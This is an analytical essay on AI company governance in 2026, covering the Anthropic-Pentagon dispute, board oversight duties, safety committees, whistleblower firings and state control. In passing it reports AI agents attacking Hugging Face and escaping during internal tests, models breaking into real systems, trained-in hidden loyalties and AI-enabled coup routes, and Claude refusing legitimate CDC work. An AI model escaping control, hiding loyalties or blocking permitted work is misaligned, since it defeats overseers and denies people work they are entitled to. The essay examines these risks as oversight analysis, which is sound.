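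Anthropic's cloud partners kept working with it while protecting their own businesses. In early March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each told customers that they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to defence. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in San Francisco. In Washington, Amazon and Google did not file their own briefs, but trade associations they belong to supported Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

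Some of Anthropic's investors reportedly urged Amodei to calm the dispute in early March, and a few contacted people they knew in the administration. None is known to have threatened to withhold money. In April, a few weeks after Lin's injunction, Amazon agreed to invest more. A group including Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation supported Anthropic in court, but these are mostly investors with social aims, not the company's main backers.

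Buyers had months to learn about the dispute before Anthropic listed its shares. Anthropic's prospectus had warned of lost opportunities, and the Pentagon's work is the clearest example so far, but the shares still opened well above the offer price.

### What its competitors accepted

Hegseth had some basis for telling Amodei that other companies would take the work. xAI agreed in February to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order.

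In its published account of its terms, OpenAI named limits similar to Anthropic's, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. But the contract allowed all lawful purposes, and its limits mostly referred back to existing law and policy. For example, it barred the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so that limit could change if the Pentagon changed its policy. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had looked opportunistic.

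OpenAI also said that it would run the model only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters in place and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei dismissed this in his memo as "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot check how the filters work in classified use. But if the filters work as OpenAI described, OpenAI has more practical ability to block a military request than Anthropic did, because Claude Gov's monitoring could not intervene and Anthropic could not see its results.

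According to press reports, Google signed a classified agreement in April that allows use of its AI model for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Under the agreement, Google would also help adjust the model's safety settings at the government's request.

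| Company | General permission | Surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as offered | Most military and intelligence uses | Prohibited by contract, whether or not the use is lawful |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Limits tied mostly to law and Pentagon policy; OpenAI keeps its own filters |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | Statement of intent, without a veto |
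| xAI, as reported | Any lawful purpose | No additional limits known |

The companies therefore disagreed mostly about who would decide what was acceptable. Anthropic wanted its two limits to hold even for legal uses. Its competitors left that decision largely to the government, though OpenAI kept some technical control.

### Should a supplier be able to limit the military?

The Pentagon's argument is better than its conduct in February. Elected officials, Congress and the courts decide which weapons and surveillance are lawful, and the public can hold at least some of them to account. A supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes over part of that decision without answering to voters. A company that sells the Air Force a plane does not choose the plane's targets. If only a few companies can build the best models and each sets its own rules, what the military can do will depend partly on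 the views of a few chief executives.

The Pentagon's case is also stronger because an AI model, unlike a plane, can refuse an instruction, and nobody can fully predict when. Katsas described how an over-constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail. A similar but far less serious problem occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nobody accused Anthropic of malice, and the company helped fix the problem, but a well-meant restriction had still blocked legitimate government work.

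Michael's more direct complaint was that a commander in the middle of an operation should not have to phone a company executive. He testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of the limits. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

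Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also held that a company can decide what it is willing to sell, and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. If the Pentagon broke a contract term, Anthropic could complain, sue or end the contract, but the term could not stop an operation because the deployed model would keep working.

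"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban the weapons, and the department can rewrite it. The government also interprets surveillance law partly in secret, so a supplier may never learn which uses officials consider lawful. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose. If so, accepting the two limits would have changed little in practice, though the Pentagon would still have conceded that a supplier can set such limits.

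The Pentagon was entitled to refuse a model that came with conditions, and Anthropic never disputed that. The Pentagon could have ended the contract in February, bought models from OpenAI and xAI, and told its contractors not to use Claude on sensitive systems. It had much less reason to stop its contractors from doing any other business with Anthropic.

The case for the remaining designation depends on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, because these, unlike the contract terms, could affect an operation. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Lin saw no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden change. Testing may be less reliable than she assumed, since Anthropic failed to notice for months that its models had broken into real systems. But that weakness affects every supplier. The government conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other model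 whose workings nobody can inspect. OpenAI says it keeps its own filters on the Pentagon's system, and it has received no such designation.

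## Which safeguards would let directors act on a safety concern?

OpenAI's directors acted on their concerns in November 2023 by voting to dismiss Sam Altman, but they failed to remove him for good. There is no public sign that any company's directors restrained an executive during the incidents of 2026. Helen Toner, who gave up her seat after voting to dismiss Altman, said in a podcast interview in November 2026 that she would certainly vote the same way again. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she would not rest hopes for the future on one person being trustworthy, and that she wants different structures with more people involved.

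In 2023 OpenAI's directors distrusted the chief executive who supplied most of their information. In 2026 staff saw the warnings, but managers did not connect them. A new safeguard could help by giving directors information that executives do not filter, or by letting the board stop work without the company collapsing.

### A legal duty to monitor

Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors of a Delaware corporation have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports its main risks to them, and they may not knowingly ignore the reports. A breach of this duty counts as disloyalty, so the company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages. But a shareholder who sues must show bad faith, and the judge in *Caremark* called such claims possibly the hardest in company law to win.

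*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made shareholder claims that directors had failed to oversee safety more credible. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such results. Blue Bell argued that it followed federal food regulations and that managers briefed the directors on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court found this insufficient because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

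Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and employees' safety complaints reached managers but not directors. According to the complaint, the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Both rulings only allowed the lawsuits to proceed, so neither court found a director liable. Boeing's insurers then settled for $237.5 million, and the company agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

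Model safety is probably "mission critical" for a company that sells little except frontier AI. If so, its directors need a regular time to discuss safety, a rule on what managers must report, and minutes that show they followed both. A good record protects directors even if they make a poor decision, because their oversight duty only requires them to pay attention.

The cases may not extend to AI safety, though. Delaware's courts have mostly applied the duty to companies that broke the law, and they are reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into US agencies. The directors' supervision of cybersecurity looked weak, but the judge saw neither bad faith nor a breach of law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial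 Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has improved the prospects for a suit over AI. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents to the state. Directors who knowingly let a company break that law would be closer to the position of Blue Bell's directors.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have the same duty of oversight as directors of any other Delaware corporation. A shareholder can sue over a breach without the minimum holding needed to sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit, so anyone who has bought Anthropic's shares since November could bring a claim. But the shareholder sues on the company's behalf for the company's losses, so harm to outsiders counts only if it causes the company a loss. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are harder to sue because they sit on the board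 of a nonprofit, which has no shareholders.

The threat of lawsuits would have added little at OpenAI in 2023, because its nonprofit had no shareholders to bring them and its directors already wanted to monitor the company. A written rule requiring notice to the board before a major release might have helped. Launching ChatGPT without notice would then have been a clear breach that the directors could describe to staff. Instead they had to accuse Altman of a general lack of candour.

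A reporting rule would probably have mattered more in 2026, but only if it required managers to tell directors about specific events, such as an agent gaining internet access it should not have, whether or not anyone found them alarming. A rule that covered only serious dangers would have failed, because the managers did not recognise the early signs as dangerous.

### A safety committee with its own staff

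A committee with the power to halt a release can use it only if its members learn about a problem in time. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier set out the main design choices for such a body: what it is responsible for, its legal form, who its members are, whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has.

When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman led it and it could only make recommendations, Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. Altman has since left the committee, and the 2025 restructuring confirmed the committee's power to stop a release. But it still has no publicly known staff, so its members rely largely on material that management prepares.

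Since the financial crisis, Federal Reserve rules have required large banks to have a risk committee of directors and a chief risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive. Schuett has proposed a similar safeguard for AI companies, an internal audit department that answers to the board instead of senior management. It would check whether the company's safety procedures work and could also receive concerns from staff.

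A few engineers working for the committee could read incident records, attend safety reviews and repeat some of the company's tests. The committee would need a budget fixed in advance. It would also need to hire the engineers itself and pay them mostly in cash, since engineers with a lot of company stock would lose money from the delays they recommended. OpenAI Group must already give the Foundation reasonable resources, so the committee could ask for all of this without changing the agreement with California.

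Good safety researchers are scarce, and a committee that takes ten of them leaves the company with ten fewer people to fix problems. This is a real loss, but a small one for a company with thousands of employees.

In 2023 an engineer working for the directors could have checked within a day whether Altman had misreported a lawyer's opinion about GPT-4 Turbo, by asking the lawyer and reading the review records. A power to halt releases would also have let the directors hold back one model until Altman answered their questions, a milder step than dismissing him. Hundreds of employees would have been much less likely to threaten to resign over a delay of a few weeks. But the directors had lost confidence in Altman generally, so they might have dismissed him anyway.

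A veto over releases did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during internal tests. The committee would also need to approve the conditions under which the company runs its most capable models internally, and any restart of that work after an outage or escape.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner said that companies must let independent examiners test their systems and check whether the companies do what they claim. However, when OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026, she said that there was no settled science of how to develop AI safely, according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules before restarting a test, but it is much harder to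 certify that those rules were good enough.

Financial auditors work to accepted standards and answer to directors. Since 2002 the audit committee of a listed American company, not its management, has had to hire and oversee the firm that audits its accounts. The White House accord leaves most such details to the companies.

Illinois has passed a law that would require audits from 2028, but it might not survive until then. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* reports that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring independent evaluations, safety plans or incident reports. Wiblin relies on a leaked text and is openly critical of it. A company can reasonably prefer one national standard to several state ones, but if the national standard is weaker, the proposal fits poorly with Anthropic's public support for outside scrutiny.

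Anthropic has voluntarily opened its offices to evaluators. In October 2026 it agreed to give staff from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, "employee-like access" to its internal tools and systems. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports an exception. Employees should not share model architectures, the basic designs of the models, because Anthropic considers the risk of leaks too high. That concern is reasonable, but some new architectures may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, so the evaluators could miss one of the most important changes.

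Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreements, Apollo Research, one of the four groups OpenAI invited in, cannot publish findings based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo may disclose a refusal to confirm and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often. But investigators often learn where to look by talking to employees, and these rules make those conversations hard to use in a public report.

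An outside evaluator would not have settled the directors' general dispute with Altman in 2023, but might have prevented the attack in 2026. OpenAI's own staff saw the early signs of that attack, so an evaluator would have helped only by recognising what those signs meant. Outside evaluators have an advantage over employees because they can take a concern above a manager. OpenAI's published terms, as far as they are known, concern what evaluators may tell the public. Letting them report to the Safety and Security Committee immediately, without redactions, would be at least as valuable.

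### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Employees are the most likely to notice a problem early, but two sets of dismissals at OpenAI suggest that telling directors or outsiders about one can be risky. OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. By his own account, he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its technology. After a serious security incident, he also sent the memo to some directors. He recalled that executives were angry and that the personnel department gave him a formal warning.

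OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, Silicon UK reported. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He has also claimed that OpenAI told him he was fired, rather than warned again, because of the security memo.

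A spokeswoman for OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and she disputed his description of the company's security. Both sides may be partly right, since the alleged leak could have started the process and the memo could have made the penalty harsher. Sending a security memo to directors is not a leak, because they have authority over the company and need to know about its security. If executives punished him for sending it, they interfered with the board's work.

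### The three dismissals of 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, two days after it signed the White House accord. All three worked on safety, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

The dispute began with an article in The Information about a model design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside safety researcher. About a week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

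| Employee | Work at OpenAI | The employee's account |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Monitoring models' written reasoning; main technical contact for METR | A manager objected to how he communicated with METR, without details and only verbally |
| Mikita Balesni | Testing whether models follow their developers' intentions; work on limits shared between companies | A manager objected that he spoke too much to outside safety groups; he denies sharing secrets |
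| Jasmine Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough | She opened a sensitive email by accident, through access that the IT department had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes |

Korbak and colleagues denied leaking to The Information and wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They asked OpenAI to bring in outside auditors as it had promised, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for working with outside groups. They also claimed that Balesni had coordinated his work with board members and senior executives. The board members could confirm or deny this, but none is known to have done so publicly.

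OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes their statement at length. The leaders accepted the need to monitor models and promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks. OpenAI signed those contracts in November, including one with METR, so Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals to drop METR did not come true.

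Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Disappearing messages fit a leak, but security-minded people also use them routinely. OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of open criticism, which is some evidence for its account. Three weeks before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" to be allowed to say it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. But in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he had spent months warning about the loss of monitoring and believed this was the real reason he was fired.

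The company's handling of the letter is a problem even if the dismissals were justified. The three had written to the committee that supervises safety, but management, whose conduct they were complaining about, replied instead. An independent lawyer could have examined the phones, the emails and the company's policies for the committee, which could have published a conclusion without revealing secrets. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If she is right, the dismissals have also weakened OpenAI's new evaluations.

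### What California law protects

California has long barred employers from punishing workers who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or to someone in the company who can investigate it. Aschenbrenner's complaint did not fit this rule well, because weak security is not necessarily illegal.

Since January 2026, the frontier AI act has given added protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority inside the company, even if the company has broken no law. A large developer must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it and share their reports with its directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their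 dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

For the staff dismissed in October, the act probably does not protect conversations with METR and Redwood Research, because neither is a government body. It might protect the warnings that Korbak gave inside the company, if he could show that they described a specific enough danger. None of the three dismissed staff is publicly known to have sued.

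A quarterly summary would also have been too slow to be much use between late May and 11 July. The staff who noticed OpenAI's agents communicating in May were not accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so they had no reason to use a whistleblower channel. Direct access to directors is more useful when an employee thinks managers are hiding or dismissing a problem. The situation in 2023 was closer to that, but Murati and Sutskever did reach the directors. They lacked a safe way to record their evidence so that the directors could later show it to other employees. An ombudsperson like Boeing's might have provided one.

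### Pay that does not punish a pause

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, used the OpenAI crisis to argue in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that unusual company structures are a weak defence against pressure to make a profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, similarly describes how a company with a social mission can gradually put profit first because the people it depends on, especially investors and key employees, want it to. Changing how staff are paid might help with this problem, but a better committee would not.

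Staff have reason to oppose a pause if it cancels a share sale they were counting on, as Altman's dismissal threatened to do in 2023. A company could promise that a tender offer will go ahead on a fixed date, at a price set before any safety decision. But outside buyers like Thrive Capital would want the right to withdraw after bad news, so the company would have to buy the shares itself. OpenAI could hardly have afforded that in 2023 without Thrive or Microsoft.

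Once listed, Anthropic could afford a cheaper version, in which it pays employees cash to cover part of the fall in the share price after a safety delay. Suppose each of its roughly 5,300 employees had planned to sell $1 million of shares and the price fell by 10%. Covering the whole loss would cost $530 million, about 0.2% of the cash that Anthropic had after its listing and private sale. Real holdings vary much more between employees, and outside shareholders would object that nobody compensates them. Directors could answer that the payments would let them delay a model without a staff revolt.

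Companies can also stop using equity to keep people quiet. OpenAI's exit papers let it cancel shares that former staff had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, said he gave up his equity to remain free to criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After the terms became public, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped them. In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises, and released the people who had signed them.

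In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter against such confidentiality terms. The letter also called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, which California's act now requires. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the letter for giving few details of the dangers.

Better share-sale terms might have changed the events of November 2023 more than any rule about information. With their money safe, some employees who signed the letter might have waited to hear the directors' reasons. Others were loyal to Altman, and they would still have had Microsoft's offer of jobs. There is less reason to think pay affected the incidents of 2026, when many OpenAI employees petitioned for a slower pace. The next test may come at Anthropic, where most staff must wait until May 2027 to sell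 their shares freely. Its directors would need to agree on any compensation well before they consider a particular delay, because a payment announced during a safety dispute would look like a bribe.

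## Should directors, owners or the state have the last word?

Better information, a permanent staff and different pay would make it easier for directors to stop a dangerous model, but people disagree about whether directors should have that power. Some would leave the decision to the owners, who bear the financial loss, and others to the government, because AI may become a weapon. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic now want rules that would bind every developer.

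### Directors with a mission

Directors can ask for internal documents, question the researchers and vote the same day. If they own no shares and do no business with the company, they lose no money when a model stays unreleased. Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, argued that developers have "a lot of power to unilaterally improve the situation" by strengthening safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risk. He took the seat because he believed "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". A government official would usually need a law to require the same changes.

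The best reply to the case for directors is that nobody elected them. Their decisions could affect people all over the world, yet the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. Judges and central bankers are unelected too, but elected officials choose them, and they work under public laws and explain their decisions. Ben Bernanke needed the Senate's approval to run the Federal Reserve and testified to Congress regularly, but he became an Anthropic trustee without approval from the Senate or shareholders and doesn't have to explain his decisions to the public.

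Christiano thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, and he does not claim that directors are enough.

### Owners and founders

The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case for owners in a 1970 essay. He argued that an executive who spends shareholders' money on social aims is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which is a job for elected officials. On this view, directors should earn a profit within the law and leave legislators to decide what the law forbids.

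Founders who keep control also argue that it brings stability. Google's founders told buyers of its shares in 2004 that their voting structure would make it "harder for outside parties to take over or influence Google", so that management could plan for the long term. A founder with a majority of the votes can also delay a model without anyone else's approval, and it is clear who is responsible for a bad decision. Anthropic's founders make a similar promise. On the day of the listing, according to Moran, Dario Amodei said the goal was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time".

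Owners bear only part of the loss, though. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, however much damage the company does to others. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months misaligned AI agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A share price reflects such harm only if investors expect the company to pay for it. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading despite its models' break-ins that summer. The break-ins did little known damage, so investors may have been right to ignore them, but the rise is not evidence that the market punishes carelessness.

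A large court award would give owners a much stronger reason to be careful. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, and California is suing OpenAI. Until a court makes such an award, Friedman's argument has a gap, because he relied on the law to set the limits and Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI.

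Market discipline also works badly on the people who control these companies. Customers can leave, but no outside shareholder can remove Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk.

### The state

In 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known case for giving the state the last word. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would be the most powerful military weapon in existence, and that democratic governments should control it as they control armies. "You can't have random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button," he wrote. He argued that the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested", while courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries.

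He imagined something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, and did not expect the army to employ the researchers. The leading labs would more or less voluntarily merge into a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies. Congress would pay, and the Senate would confirm the officials in charge. Private companies could sell civilian applications once the dangerous period had passed.

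Spying is the most practical part of the argument for state control. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model if it made the theft a top priority. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and claims that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly" penetrated. It cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. Outsiders cannot check the claim about the labs, and people who want a national project have reason to stress it. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake because he invests in AI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

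The Pentagon's principle in its dispute with Anthropic, that no supplier may veto a lawful military use, covers only what the military does with a product it has bought. Someone can accept it in full and still think the government should not decide what a company trains or what it sells to other customers.

A reply to Aschenbrenner, *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, questions the comparison with the atomic bomb. A secret project helps if there is one hard step that a rival cannot easily reproduce, but for most military technology, a government has to control a whole industry to keep its lead. The software built around AI models seems unlikely to be such a step, since the writer's start-up built an effective version with a few engineers in a few months. Advanced chips seem more likely to be one, but a government can restrict chip exports without taking over a lab.

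Aschenbrenner admitted he was "not confident that a government project would be competent". His own history of the atomic bomb supports that doubt. American officials made the physicist Enrico Fermi wait months for an initial $6,000, and later ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. Aschenbrenner forecast that Washington's mood would darken around 2026 or 2027 and that a government project would be under way by 2028. By December 2026 the mood had changed, but Trump had chosen a voluntary accord and a task force without statutory powers.

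### Nationalisation, whole or partial

Some people on the left want the government to take over the companies for other reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to "oligarchs". He opens with Anthropic's proposal that regulators should block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and treats it as permission to kill up to 50. That is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful. His broader complaint, that a company helped to draft the rule for when the public may stop it, is stronger.

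Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders want the United States to consider rescuing OpenAI and Anthropic by nationalising them if the market shows that the companies cannot cover their costs, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of their article in The Guardian. They think the labs would still be valuable to the public, and that under state control the labs could develop AI as a public good. Buying a failing company would be much cheaper than buying a successful one. In November, however, investors valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars.

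Trump's version of state ownership involves a financial stake without control. When TIME asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model is the 2025 deal in which the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and received no board seat. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, worth about $43 billion at its March valuation. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked Republicans for backing such stakes after years of calling their opponents socialists.

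A non-voting government stake would do nothing for safety and might do harm. The government could not vote on a release, but it would lose money if the company delayed one. Officials who are supposed to decide whether a model is safe would then have the same interest in selling it as the other shareholders.

*Soft Nationalization* (2024), by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that Washington would add control over the labs piece by piece, using whichever policy tools national security seemed to require, rather than take them over outright. So far this forecast has held up better than Aschenbrenner's. In 2026 officials used export controls, procurement law and voluntary testing on the companies, without owning any of them. But nobody debates such an arrangement as a whole. Congress could set limits on a nationalised lab in the law that created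 it, but it never voted on the current mix of controls.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer writes that every big advance in communications technology has brought calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. That history is a fair reason to be wary of the motives behind such calls, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because the heads of earlier industries did not usually warn that they might lose control of their own products.

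### A few officials and their machines

The most serious objection to state control comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally today needs help from soldiers, police, civil servants and workers, and many of them may refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group would no longer need their help.

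Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government or a chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to the systems it helps to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons that nobody else could match. Merging the labs into one national project would make the third easier.

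Their argument is a problem for Aschenbrenner, because he makes half of it himself. He warns in a footnote that a chief executive could overthrow the government without help from the lab's employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. If so, a president with the same technology would not need the cooperation of the generals, whose refusal is one of Aschenbrenner's main safeguards. Requiring the Senate to confirm the officials in charge would help a little, but it would check them only when they were appointed.

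The same problem applies equally to founders. Musk's co-founders refused him control of OpenAI in 2017 largely for this reason, and the idea of one company dominating the others is still discussed. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Sam Altman told staff about three proposals the industry had discussed. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. There is no sign that he endorsed it.

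*AI-Enabled Coups* mostly recommends spreading power. It says that models should refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and that independent experts should check them for hidden loyalties. It also says that several companies and branches of government should have access to the strongest systems. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring Congress to approve important uses of AI by the executive branch, roughly as the Senate approves senior appointments.

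No one has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about what future systems could do. It depends on AI replacing soldiers and officials, not just helping them. That has not happened, but the Pentagon's refusal to accept a contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons makes it less far-fetched.

### Sharing control

Amodei's proposals are the most detailed by a chief executive for giving the government part of the decision. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's framework for a federal law, says Congress should override state laws only if it passes something at least as strong. Whether Anthropic's leaked draft bill meets that condition depends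 on what would replace the state rules it bars.

In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in what models can do, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". The plan has three stages:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
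- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Altman and Musk supported him, but Musk doubted that research would slow and thought companies would only withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If Musk is right, the plan would do little about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before any release.

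The legal objection is that competitors who agree to limit output normally break antitrust law. Amodei conceded that some coordination would be "legally challenging" and need the government's help. Trump refused it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his answer, "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly. China has some reason to think so, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses him of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and start an arms race.

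Other critics questioned Amodei's motives. A slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead, and the essay appeared ten weeks before Anthropic's listing, so some readers took it for marketing. His later actions are weak evidence against that reading. On 30 November, after the money had been raised, he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued and that he promised a longer delay if security was not good enough by January. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which is very little time to learn whether a model is trustworthy.

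The announcement came with principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a model and before using it internally, and a regulator could forbid a release. The internal-use rule would cover a stage that the White House's voluntary pre-release tests largely miss. Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman said "society" would have to decide how far to go, but it cannot do that until a legislature or regulator has the power to act for it.

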